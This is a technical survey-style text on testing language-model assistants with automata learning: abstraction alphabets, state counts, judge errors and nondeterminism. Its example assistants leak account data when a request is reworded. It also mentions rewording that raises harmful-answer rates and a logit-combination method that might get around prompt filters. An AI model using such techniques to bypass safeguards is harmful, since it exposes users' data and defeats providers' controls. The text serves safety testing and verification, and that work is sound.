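Protocol messages carry numbers, names and other data, so they too can vary almost endlessly. In *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues illustrate the usual solution with a small login system. A user registers once with a name and a password, and can then log in and out. Names and passwords can be any whole numbers, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. The adapter, which they call a mapper, gives the learner only four symbols: register, correct login, wrong login and log out.

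The mapper must store the registered name and password so that, when the learner selects a wrong login, it can send a different combination. It then passes the answer back as a symbol. The same message can be a correct login in one run and a wrong one in another. An adapter for the support assistant must likewise store the security code that the assistant issued, since a message containing a code counts as V only if the code matches.

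Aarts and colleagues prove that a correct model of the symbols, combined with the mapper, allows everything the real system can do, though it may also allow behaviour the real system never shows. If the mapper sorts thousands of replies under "refuse", for example, the model predicts a refusal but not its wording. Such a model is enough to check a safety property, because if it allows nothing forbidden, the real system does nothing forbidden either.

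Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), in *Model Learning*, note that researchers normally design such abstractions by hand, and that merging a fixed series of actions into one symbol reduces the number of inputs. In a real assistant, V might stand for three messages: a request to verify, an account number and a code. The learner would then never test what happens when a user asks for the balance halfway through verification.

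### When one test covers a whole class

Each symbol stands for a class of real messages, and the adapter usually sends only one or a few of them. Two messages are interchangeable if swapping one for the other never changes the immediate reply symbol or any later one, whatever messages come before or after. A test with one message covers the whole class if all its messages are interchangeable.

If this holds for every symbol, a tester can turn any conversation into the tested one by swapping one message at a time, without changing the reply symbols. With 1,000 wordings of A, the single test AAA would cover a billion conversations.

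An assumption of this kind is usually called a "uniformity hypothesis", and Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) list it among the fundamental hypotheses of testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) show in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that it is a strong assumption. If every input in a class has the same correct output and the same actual output, one successful test per class proves the whole program correct. They conclude that testers cannot generally obtain such perfect classes. Testing by classes goes wrong only when a class contains both successes and failures and the tester happens to pick a success.

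For some software, however, a few inputs provably represent all the others. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) studies systems that check conditions on the current input and calculate an output from it. In one example, the inputs are whole numbers. There are six possible conditions, such as "even" or "greater than zero", and five possible output formulas, such as 2*x* and *x*².

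Four inputs, −11, −2, 7 and 14, are enough for this example. Any two conditions that can both hold do so for at least one of these numbers, and each number gives a different result under each formula. (The number 2 would be a poor choice, because 2*x* and *x*² both give 4.) If two machines built from these conditions and formulas agree on every sequence of the four numbers, they agree on every sequence of whole numbers.

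The proof requires the tester to know all the conditions and formulas that might occur, as well as an upper limit on the number of states. For learning, Huang and Peleska assume that an analysis of the program's code supplies the conditions and formulas. Nobody has a list of these for a language model, even with access to its weights.

### Two wordings of one request

Suppose the developers have repaired the support assistant, and it now refuses "What is the balance on my account?" (A1) however often an unverified user asks. But it immediately answers the same user's "Remind me how much I have left" (A2).

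If the adapter always sends A1, the learner learns a two-state model that satisfies the specification. The assistant passes all 80 tests of the W-method suite with *k* = 2, and the tester reports that, if the assistant has at most four states, it never discloses data before V. This is true when the user sends A1, but a user who sends A2 gets the data with the first message. This failure is in a class that the tester has marked as tested, and a larger *k* would only add longer sequences of A1.

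If the adapter instead picks a wording at random, the assistant seems to behave randomly, although it always gives the same answer to the same words. LearnLib, the software library that Aarts and colleagues used, crashes when this happens. Sending each query five times and keeping the majority answer can remove the apparent noise, but it can also hide a disclosure. If the adapter picks A2 one time in ten, the majority answer to A is "refuse" more than 99% of the time, in which case the learner does not record the disclosure. At least one of the five replies nevertheless contains the data 41% of the time. A tester who varies the wording should therefore run the monitor on every reply before taking the majority.

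Two wordings can also get the same first reply but lead to different replies later. The assistant might refuse a third wording, "Has my salary arrived?", but then answer the next request. A tester who compared only first replies would put this wording in the same class as A1 and miss the failure one turn later.

Language models can be extremely sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues reworded a question for Phi-4. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, a tester would need about 3 million answers with the original wording but only 15 with the new one. This single example shows how large the effect can be, but it is little evidence of the effect's usual size.

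Safe responses to a thousand wordings are also weak evidence about the next hundred thousand, because Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of prompts.

Hamlet and Taylor say that testers with imperfect classes must sample each class repeatedly. If 1% of the wordings of A behave differently, 299 random wordings give a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Doing this for all twelve cells of the original assistant's table would take 3,588 conversations. The guarantee is statistical and depends on how the tester samples the wordings.

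Hamlet and Taylor also found that dividing inputs into classes, as testers usually do it, adds little more confidence than random testing. It is more useful for finding failures, if the classes are narrow and built around failures the tester expects. For the support assistant, "requests that mention a lost card" would be a better class to add than a second version of "requests for data".

### Splitting a symbol that behaves in two ways

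A tester who discovers that a class is mixed can split it. Howar, Steffen and Merten automated this step in *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* (2011), so the learner can start with a crude alphabet and improve it as it learns.

Their example is a program that receives numbered messages and accepts a new one only if its number is odd or even as expected. The program's counter grows forever, so it has infinitely many states. The learner starts with two symbols, "message" and "read", and always sends message 0 for "message". It then receives a counterexample: message 72, read, message 73. The program accepts both of these messages, but when the learner sends message 0, read, message 0, the program ignores the second message.

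To find the cause, the algorithm replaces the messages in the counterexample with the standard ones, from left to right. Replacing 72 with 0 doesn't change the output, but replacing 73 with 0 does. The algorithm therefore splits "message" into two symbols, which turn out to represent even and odd numbers. The learner then finds a correct model with four states.

Howar and colleagues call the evidence for splitting a class a witness. It consists of an earlier sequence, two inputs from the same class and a continuation, such that swapping one input for the other changes the output. A witness is exactly a violation of the condition that one test covers the class. For the repaired assistant, the sequence VR, the inputs A1 and A2, and an empty continuation form a witness. To decide where a new wording belongs, the adapter sends it after VR and checks whether the assistant refuses.

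Classifying each new wording this way takes one conversation per relevant witness. The classification is provisional, because a wording that behaves like A1 after VR may behave differently after another history.

Splitting adds little to the learner's work. With 30 states, a final alphabet of 20 symbols and counterexamples of up to 30 inputs, Howar and colleagues' bound is 19,500 membership queries, compared with 18,000 for a fixed alphabet. But the algorithm splits a class only when it receives a counterexample that exposes the difference, and it will never receive one if the conformance tester always uses A1.

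Aarts and colleagues built a tool, Tomte, that also handles classes that depend on earlier messages. During learning, it gives every name and number a new value. During testing, it repeats values to find where the system checks whether two values are equal. Distinguishing every potentially relevant equality in the login system would take 164 symbols, and their learner struggled with more than 20. Tomte needed only seven. It works only for systems that do nothing with data except compare values for equality, so it can't handle systems that interpret sentences.

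In *Inferring Automata with State-Local Alphabet Abstractions*, Isberner, Howar and Steffen refine the alphabet separately for each state. In the repaired assistant, A1 and A2 need different symbols only before verification, because a verified user gets the data either way.

The method of Howar and colleagues requires the underlying system to be deterministic, and most deployed language models are not. If an assistant disclosed data on A1 one time in ten, two identical conversations would have different outcomes 18% of the time. The algorithm could then attribute a chance difference to the wording. A tester should rerun both wordings several times before splitting a symbol.

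### Which symbols suit a language model

According to Isberner and colleagues, an alphabet must be small enough for learning to finish in reasonable time and expressive enough for the system to behave deterministically. These requirements conflict sharply for language models. The table compares four alphabets of illustrative sizes for a system with 30 states. The last column assumes that one sequence distinguishes all the states.

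| Alphabet | Symbols | Learner's queries (|*I*|*n*²) | W-method tests with *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100,000 | 90 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Prompt templates | 200 | 180,000 | 241 million |
| Tool results | 30 | 27,000 | 837,930 |
| Dialogue acts | 20 | 18,000 | 252,630 |

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. In a token alphabet, each symbol stands for exactly one input, so no class can be mixed. But the table makes this alphabet look more practical than it is, because a model of token sequences needs far more than 30 states to keep track of half-finished words and sentences. Token alphabets are realistic only if the tester limits them to a few tokens.

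A prompt template is a fixed sentence with slots, such as "What is the [balance/last payment] on my [savings/current] account?" The tester can list every message the adapter might send, so the result applies to a well-defined set of texts, but most of what real users write will fall outside that set.

A dialogue act is the purpose of a message, such as asking, confirming or starting over. V, A and R are dialogue acts. Dialogue acts give the smallest alphabet and the simplest specifications, but their classes are the widest, which makes them the most likely to be mixed.

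An alphabet of tool calls suits assistants that act through other programs. The tester simulates the tools, so the inputs are tool results such as "record found" or "access denied", and the outputs are the assistant's calls. A call has a name and arguments in a fixed format, so the adapter can often classify it without interpreting prose. A rule such as "never call the refund tool before the identity check succeeds" is also easy to formalise. However, this alphabet misses anything the assistant only says in the chat, including disclosures.

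A tester can combine alphabets, using dialogue acts for the user's messages and tool results for everything else. With the sizes in the table, this gives 50 symbols and 45,000 queries.

### Turning replies into symbols

The specification uses the judge's labels for replies to identify failures, and the learner uses the same labels to tell states apart.

A simple judge may be enough for both. For the original support assistant, the judge could use only two labels, "data" and "no data", and the continuation AA would still separate all four states. The tester could also create a test account with an unusual balance, such as $4,731.86, and search for that number in each reply. This would catch most disclosures but miss paraphrases such as "a little under five thousand dollars".

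A person or another language model usually has to judge whether a reply meets a requirement about harmful or misleading advice. The judge's error rate varies with the task and the texts. For example, GPT-5.2 made few mistakes when telling test transcripts from real ones in the set that Williams and colleagues used, but models did worse on the set that Li and colleagues collected. A tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors on replies from the system under test, with people supplying the correct labels.

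A false alarm is a harmless reply that the judge labels as forbidden. If a judge made this mistake in 5% of 18,000 queries, it would raise 900 false alarms. A person would need 15 hours to read them at one minute each.

These mistakes also introduce errors into the learned model. Suppose the judge labels the refusal after RA as "data". The learner then assigns R and the empty history to different states, adding one that doesn't exist. The model checker predicts a disclosure after RA, and the dispatcher replays the sequence. If the assistant gives the same reply and the judge mislabels it again, the replay will seem to confirm a disclosure that never happened, and only a different judge can expose the error.

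A false alarm can hide a real failure if the loop stops checking a property after the monitor's first report, as Pellen and colleagues' loop did. If the judge is unreliable, someone should confirm each report before the loop drops the property.

A false "pass" is a forbidden reply that the judge accepts. With the original assistant, three conversations in the *k* = 2 suite for the two-state hypothesis (AAAA, RAAA and VRAAA) contain the disclosure. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each disclosure, it has a one in a thousand chance of missing all three.

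But a judge can make the same mistake every time. Suppose the third reply is "I'm sorry, I can't share your balance of $312 until you verify", and the judge accepts it because it looks like a refusal. The labels then match those of a safe assistant on every test, so neither more tests nor a larger *k* will reveal the fault. Checking alarms by hand won't help either, because this reply never raises one. The tester also needs people to read a sample of the replies that passed, preferably including some with planted disclosures. If the judge catches all of 299 varied disclosures, its miss rate for disclosures of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence.

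### Letting a language model propose the alphabet

Designing an alphabet by hand takes time and knowledge of the application, but language models can do part of the work. *Formal Methods Meet AI Guidance for Correct Software Development* (2026) describes a method for web applications that prompts a language model twice. The first prompt is to read the source code and list every interaction available to a user. A person then removes errors from the list and decides which interactions to merge. The second prompt is to turn the edited list into symbols and write the code that carries them out. The method produced a usable alphabet for a real web application.

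*WebMAC* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that takes test scenarios for a web application and divides each input's possible values into classes. It then combines classes from different inputs using PICT, a Microsoft tool. Four inputs with five classes each have 625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen tests can include every pair of classes from different inputs.

Source code lists buttons, forms and links, so a reviewer can compare the proposed alphabet with it. For a chat assistant, that list might contain only "send message". A language model can still suggest dialogue acts and wordings for that entry, but no document shows whether the suggestions are complete. Records of real conversations are the best available check. If many recorded messages fit no symbol, the alphabet has gaps.

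The tester should also check that the messages generated for each symbol match its intended meaning. One way is to give the messages, without their labels, to a second person or model and see whether they assign the same symbols. Without this check, if a message meant as V only asks how verification works, the tester would wrongly conclude that the assistant is broken.

People would agree that A1 and A2 both ask for the balance, yet the repaired assistant treats them differently, so messages with the same meaning are not always interchangeable. The tester therefore has to send several wordings of each symbol after the same histories, continue each conversation in the same way, and split any symbol whose wordings consistently lead to different results.

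## How many states a language model has

The query and test counts for the four alphabets assumed a system with 30 states. Nobody knows how many states a deployed language model has, but its design sets an upper limit, and a simple experiment can establish a lower limit.

### The limit set by the context window

A language model calculates the probabilities of the next token from a limited stretch of text, its context window. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. If two histories leave the same text in the window, the model gives the same probabilities for whatever follows, so it can't have more states than there are possible windows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens, there are about 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible windows.

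In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) formally describe a language model as a Markov chain, which moves between states at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each possible window is a state, and generating a token leads to the window with that token added. With a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a window of up to *K* tokens, the chain has *T* + *T*² + … + *T*ᴷ states. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and the researchers wrote out its whole transition table. For GPT-3, they estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text.

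The user writes some of the tokens during a test, but this doesn't change the number of states. A longer window does increase it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of a real window, which would raise the exponent from 5,000 to 1,280,000. The theorems about finite-state systems therefore apply to a language model only in principle.

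### How many histories a tester can tell apart

Most possible context windows contain gibberish, and many others differ in ways that never affect a reply. Histories belong to the same class if every continuation gets the same replies after each of them, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem the smallest machine with the system's behavior has exactly one state per class. A tester can therefore prove that a system has at least *N* states by finding *N* histories and, for each pair, a continuation that gets different replies.

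Suppose a user gives a model a ten-letter code and later asks for it back. There are 26¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, possible codes, and each requires a different answer. A model that can recall any of them must therefore have at least 1.4 × 10¹⁴ states, whatever its design. At one cent per conversation, visiting each of these states once would cost $1.4 trillion, and adding an eleventh letter would multiply the cost by 26.

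A tester can establish this bound with 299 randomly chosen codes. If the model repeats all of them correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that it would repeat at least 99% of all codes, which still means about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ states.

The same counting argument applies to models that store everything they have read in a memory of fixed size. Storing ten letters takes 48 bits, and a long enough text exceeds any fixed number of bits. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limits how well such models can copy text, while a two-layer transformer, the design behind most current language models, can copy strings of exponential length. It also found that pretrained transformers were far better than fixed-memory models at retrieving information from their context. The ability to copy and retrieve text makes transformers useful, but it also gives them an enormous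 number of states.

### When a coarse alphabet removes these states

A tester of the support assistant can reply that codes are irrelevant. If V, A and R are the only inputs, the adapter never sends a code, so the learner never reaches the states that store one. The output labels can also merge states. If the tester added the 26 letters as inputs but the judge used only the labels "data" and "no data", the judge would give every repeated code the same label. All 26¹⁰ histories would then fall into one class, unless the code affected a later disclosure.

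The tester builds every conversation from a fixed alphabet of sentences and compares the labels of the replies instead of their texts. If the answers are repeatable, the learner can distinguish two conversation histories only when some continuation from the alphabet leads to different labels. Restricting the inputs or merging labels can never increase the number of states it can distinguish. That number is small if the labels of all later replies depend on only a few facts about the conversation.

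A model can have many states even with a small alphabet. Suppose the tester adds the input "List my requests so far" and treats different lists as different outputs. Sequences of ten inputs drawn from V, A and R then lead to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 distinguishable states. Labelling every list "no data" would merge them.

The reply also fails when the requirement depends on the hidden detail. Suppose the assistant verifies users by a ten-letter security code. An adapter like the one for the login system can store the code so that the learned model doesn't have to, but it treats all wrong codes as the same. If the developers left in a master code that unlocks every account, a test with a random wrong code would have a 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁴ chance of finding it.

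### What networks can keep track of

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that if this memory consists of *D* numbers with *p* bits each, the network is equivalent to an automaton with 2ᵖᴰ states. With 1,000 numbers of 16 bits, that is about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ states. A count of possible states doesn't show which finite-state rules a network can follow, but a recurrent network can follow any such rule if its memory is large enough.

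A transformer instead keeps the earlier tokens available and combines them at each position by a weighted average, called attention. Its numerical precision affects what it can track in texts of unlimited length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts the possibilities into four levels, each including those above it in the table. The examples from a support assistant are invented.

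| Level | Change to memory | Example | Transformers without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Write a value once | A breach locks the account for good | Fixed precision covers exactly this level |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite a value | V verifies the user, R cancels it | Extra precision inside the attention average covers part of this level |
| Soluble | Update a value from its old one | The assistant counts refusals and starts again after three | Precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length covers exactly this level, for an idealised form of attention |
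| General | Swap values | The user keeps swapping the names of five accounts | Logarithmic precision is not enough, if a conjecture about circuits holds |

The original support assistant is at the third level because AAA returns it to its starting state. Its specification is at the second level because each V or R overwrites the previous status.

Li and Cotterell (2025) prove the result in the first row in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*. They assume ordinary soft attention that looks only at earlier positions, no information about token positions, and a fixed number of bits however long the text is. Such a transformer can follow exactly those automata that never return to a state they have left. It therefore cannot follow the specification, which returns to "locked" after every V followed by R. In their experiments, transformers handled longer strings perfectly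 when the theory predicted they could, and consistently made errors otherwise.

Small changes in the assumptions move these boundaries. The 2026 hierarchy paper cites work by Nowak and colleagues showing that fixed-precision transformers can also follow some second-level automata if the computer adds rounded numbers from left to right in the usual way.

The second row has an odd consequence. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, study C-RASP, a small programming language that theorists use to describe what transformers can do. A C-RASP program can count, so it can check whether brackets balance or whether a text contains more *a*s than *b*s. No finite-state machine can do either for texts of every length. But C-RASP can't express the rule "the text ends in *b* followed only by *e*s". With V for *b* and A for *e*, this rule picks out exactly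 the histories after which the user is verified. These transformers can thus keep an unlimited count but can't reliably remember which of two events came last. (Under Li and Cotterell's stricter assumptions, even brackets with limited nesting are out of reach.)

Counting adds far fewer states than recall does. A count of one kind of token in a 1,000-token window can take at most 1,001 values.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) illustrates the last row with the shell game, in which a player follows an object under one of several cups while someone swaps them. A transformer of fixed depth can't follow the object through arbitrarily many swaps if the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth however long the input is, while the depth of NC¹ circuits may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

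These impossibility results all concern one fixed network and texts of every length, but a deployed model has a bounded window. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that low-precision transformers with ordinary attention can follow any finite automaton up to a chosen text length, if their depth and width can grow with the logarithm of that length. So the impossibility results don't rule out a large model following the assistant's rules throughout a conversation that fits in its window.

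The 2026 hierarchy's benchmark, StateBench, tests whether trained models actually do so, using sequences of up to 64,000 updates. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell sharply as the sequences grew longer, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. A model might therefore follow a small state machine in short conversations and lose track in long ones. A learner that saw only the short conversations would wrongly propose the small machine as its hypothesis.

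### Small networks with huge automata

Bergsträßer and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of states cannot be estimated from the size of the network. They construct transformers that count up to 2^(2ᴺ), although the network's size grows only polynomially with *N*. The count reaches 4.3 billion for *N* = 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for *N* = 6. An equivalent automaton can need doubly exponentially many states. The proof assumes unique hard attention, in which each position reads from exactly one other position, but they say their results carry over to fixed-precision arithmetic.

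Having a model's weights doesn't make it easy to bound the number of states. For these transformers, checking whether two networks accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, and under standard assumptions every algorithm for it needs at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. Jiang and colleagues note that verification is undecidable for transformers in general, so no algorithm can handle every case. These results concern contrived networks and texts far longer than any real context window, and a trained model may be much easier to analyse. But they rule out a general procedure for computing a practical bound on the number of states from a provider's weights.

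### Written reasoning

Most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, what transformers can compute this way depends on the number of steps. If that number grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, transformers stay within the same circuit classes as they do without the steps. With a polynomial number of steps, they can recognise exactly the languages that a computer can recognise in polynomial time, and with no limit on steps they can run any computation. The polynomial result assumes logarithmic precision and averaging hard attention, which spreads its weight equally over the best-matching tokens.

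Brösamle and Eckstein need neither of these assumptions. Their transformers use ordinary attention and low precision, and simulate a computation by writing out each step. The network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the model sometimes replaces its notes with a summary, the context only has to be as long as the memory the computation uses, and the network's size depends on that memory instead of the running time.

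In tests on Sudoku, small models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text passed a certain length. Larger models handled long texts better, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit precision made almost no difference.

A tester can infer little from the limits in the table about an assistant that writes out its reasoning before replying. Summaries can also keep a fact available after the original text has left the window, so a tester can't assume that the assistant has forgotten an early message just because filler has pushed it out.

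### Memory, retrieval and tools

Tools can store information outside the window. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a finite-state controller that sends commands to a tool and reads the answers. If the tool's memory has |*M*| possible contents, a single machine without the tool can do the same job with roughly |*M*| times as many states as the controller, because each of its states pairs a controller state with a tool state.

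A search tool over a fixed collection of documents has only one memory state, so it adds no states itself, although the text it retrieves enters the context window. If the assistant can change a customer record with 20 yes-or-no fields, the record multiplies the number of states by up to 2²⁰, or about a million.

The product rule holds only if the commands and answers come from finite lists and the tool processes its input using finitely many states. Otherwise, as Zubić and colleagues point out, a tool with one bit of memory could hide an unlimited computation.

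If the tool is a tape of unlimited length that the model can read and write one cell at a time, the combined system can run any computation. A finite-state controller without a tape needs at least 2ⁿ states to check whether two strings of *n* bits are equal, so no single controller can do it for every *n*, whereas one small controller with a tape can. Zubić and colleagues prove their results for recurrent models, but the argument applies to any finite-state controller, including a transformer with a bounded window.

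A memory feature that saves notes between conversations resembles such a tape. Real storage is finite, so the number of states is still finite, but a one-megabyte notes file has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, a number with more than 2.4 million digits. The context window also no longer limits how long a message can affect later replies. A conformance tester who assumes at most *k* extra states would need to support that assumption with evidence about what the assistant writes in its notes and when it reads them.

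### Counting dimensions instead of states

Weighted automata can describe some behaviours far more compactly than Mealy machines. A weighted automaton keeps a list of numbers, one for each state. When it reads an input symbol, it multiplies the list by a fixed matrix for that symbol. After the last symbol, it takes a weighted sum of the list to get the string's value, such as its probability.

Suppose the value of a string is the number of As in it. A Mealy machine that outputs this number needs infinitely many states, one for each possible count. A weighted automaton needs only two states, each of which holds a number. The first number stays at 1 and is added to the second at every A.

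The Hankel matrix shows why two are enough. It has a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and each cell holds the value of the two joined together:

| History | Nothing follows | A follows | AA follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AA | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All the rows differ, so each is a separate state under the Myhill–Nerode criterion. But the third row is twice the second minus the first, and all later rows are also linear combinations of the first two. The rank of the matrix, which is the smallest number of rows that can be combined to produce all the others, is therefore 2. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) states the general theorem that a weighted automaton can compute a function if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that the smallest such automaton has as many states as the rank. The rank of any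 finite block of the matrix is a lower bound on that number of states.

Like the Mealy machine, a weighted automaton needs at least 1.4 × 10¹⁴ states to recall the ten-letter code. Let the value be 1 if the continuation repeats the code and 0 otherwise. The matrix then has 26¹⁰ rows, each with a single 1 in a different column, so no row is a linear combination of the others.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) filled a similar matrix with logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities, in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations and recorded the scores of the 50 most likely next tokens. Matrices of much lower rank approximated this one well, and the error for a given rank hardly changed as they enlarged the matrix. They also generated a reply to one prompt by combining the model's scores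 on unrelated, nonsensical prompts. They warn that this method might get around filters that screen users' prompts.

They also prove that exact low rank in the logits is equivalent to a simple model with a short list of numbers as its memory, and that this model can copy text. This is consistent with the recall bound because a list of a few hundred numbers can store any ten-letter code, taking a different value for each one. A memory with few dimensions can therefore still have 10¹⁴ distinguishable states, so low logit rank doesn't give the tester a small Mealy machine.

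Low logit rank may still make learning possible. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns such a model with polynomially many queries. The proof requires the approximation error to fall as 1/*d*^*C*, where *d* is the rank and *C* is a sufficiently large constant. On OLMo2-1b, the error fell only as about 1/*d*^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large. The algorithm also needs the logits after every query, so a company that receives only text can't use it.

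### A proposed reduction from transformers to automata

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn a transformer into a weighted automaton that verification tools could analyse. The method first rewrites attention as a recurrent network, then fills in part of the network's Hankel matrix and extracts an automaton from it by spectral learning, a standard technique based on low-rank approximation.

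Their transformer has one attention layer and no information about token positions. Each token *i* has a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, and the last token, *n*, has a query *q*ₙ. The layer's output is

Σ *v*ᵢ e^(*q*ₙ·*k*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*q*ₙ·*k*ᵢ),

with both sums running over all tokens so far. This is an average of the values in which tokens count for more if their keys match the query.

The proposed recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a running total for each of the two sums, but both totals contain *q*ₙ, the query of the last token, which the network has not yet read when it starts. Agarwal and colleagues define a recurrent network as having a fixed starting state and an update that depends only on the previous state and the current token. Their construction violates this definition because *q*ₙ appears in the starting state and in every update. When another token arrives, the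 query changes and the network has to recalculate both totals from the first token. The proof therefore shows that running totals can compute attention for a query known in advance, but not that the transformer is equivalent to a recurrent network.

The formulas also contain a smaller mistake. Suppose two tokens each have weight 1 and their values are 2 and 4, so the correct output is 3. The update rule already produces this average, but the output rule then divides it by the total weight, 2, and returns 1.5. Removing that division corrects the mistake.

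The main problem can also be fixed, at least for a one-layer transformer. Without positions, the query depends only on which token comes last, so the network can keep a separate pair of totals for every token in the vocabulary and use the last token's pair. With 100,000 tokens and vectors of 1,000 numbers, this takes about 100 million numbers. The fix doesn't extend to deeper transformers, because the queries in the second layer depend on the whole history.

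A single layer of this kind can't model even the support assistant. Its output depends only on the last token and on how often each token has occurred, so it can't distinguish VRA from RVA, even though the assistant has to refuse the request in the first sequence and may answer it in the second.

Spectral learning doesn't need the recurrent network, because it uses only the values of whole strings, which the transformer can supply directly. The obstacle at this stage is the rank of the matrix of these values. For example, a layer could give all tokens equal weight and output the share of *a*s in the text. For a history of one *a* and *i* *b*s, followed by *j* more *b*s, the share is 1/(1 + *i* + *j*). These values form the Hilbert matrix. The rows of every leading square block of this matrix are linearly independent, so its rank is infinite, and no weighted automaton can compute even this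 simple average exactly for texts of every length.

An approximation may still be good, since low-rank matrices come very close to the Hilbert matrix. Agarwal and colleagues bound the error for strings up to a chosen length, and the bound shrinks as the low-rank approximation improves.

The size of the matrix is a more serious obstacle. Their method uses every string of up to θ tokens both as a history and as a continuation. The version of the support assistant that gives in after ten refusals first fails on a sequence of eleven inputs, so θ would have to be at least 6. With 20 possible inputs, the matrix would then have 67 million rows, 67 million columns and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ cells. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would have 10²⁰ cells even at θ = 2.

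Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is within a distance ε of a known automaton's. The number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible strings. The proof has a gap too. They claim the test gives the right answer on either side of ε, but they rely on an existing test for which acceptance is guaranteed only below ε/3 and rejection only above ε.

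The researchers acknowledge that the exponential cost kept them from trying their approach on real transformers. They suggest looking for methods that estimate the automaton without building the full matrix.

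## Random answers, wrong labels and systems that change

Even a system with few states is hard to learn if it can give different answers to the same query. L\*, L# and the other classical learners treat every recorded answer as permanently true, so one odd answer can make the learned model wrong.

Suppose the developers have repaired the support assistant, which now has only two states, unverified and verified. On the query RAA, it refuses the first request but by chance discloses the data on the second. The history R then looks different from a fresh start, so the learner adds a state that does not exist, just as it would after a judge's mistake. The disclosure is real, and a monitor should report it, but the learned model is wrong about when it happens.

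If the learner later sends RAAV and the assistant refuses both requests, the record contains two different outputs for the same inputs. No Mealy machine can produce both, so the learner has to either stop or discard one of the outputs.

Such accidents are almost certain in a large campaign. If one answer in 1,000 is odd, a tester who sends 18,000 queries should expect 18 odd answers, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 66 million.

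### Four causes

Inconsistent or wrong answers have four main causes, which need different remedies.

| Cause | What happens | Does repeating the query help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model draws each token at random | Yes, it reveals how often each answer occurs | A fixed random seed |
| Numerical variation | Rounding errors change the most likely token | Usually | Serving software that always adds numbers in the same order |
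| Persistent mislabelling | The judge tends to give the same wrong label | No | A different judge, or people |
| A changed system | The provider updates the model, prompt or tools | No, it mixes two versions | A fixed version and regular reruns |

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so its answers should be repeatable, but in practice they often are not.

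Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

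The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The computation is repeatable for a given batch, but a user cannot control the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is.

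A tiny rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a token's probability varied negligibly when it was near 0 or 1 and significantly when it was between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge that only looks for account data would give most of the resulting texts the same label. The label is most likely to change when the model is almost undecided between refusing and answering. Rounding differences affect reasoning models more, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a small difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought.

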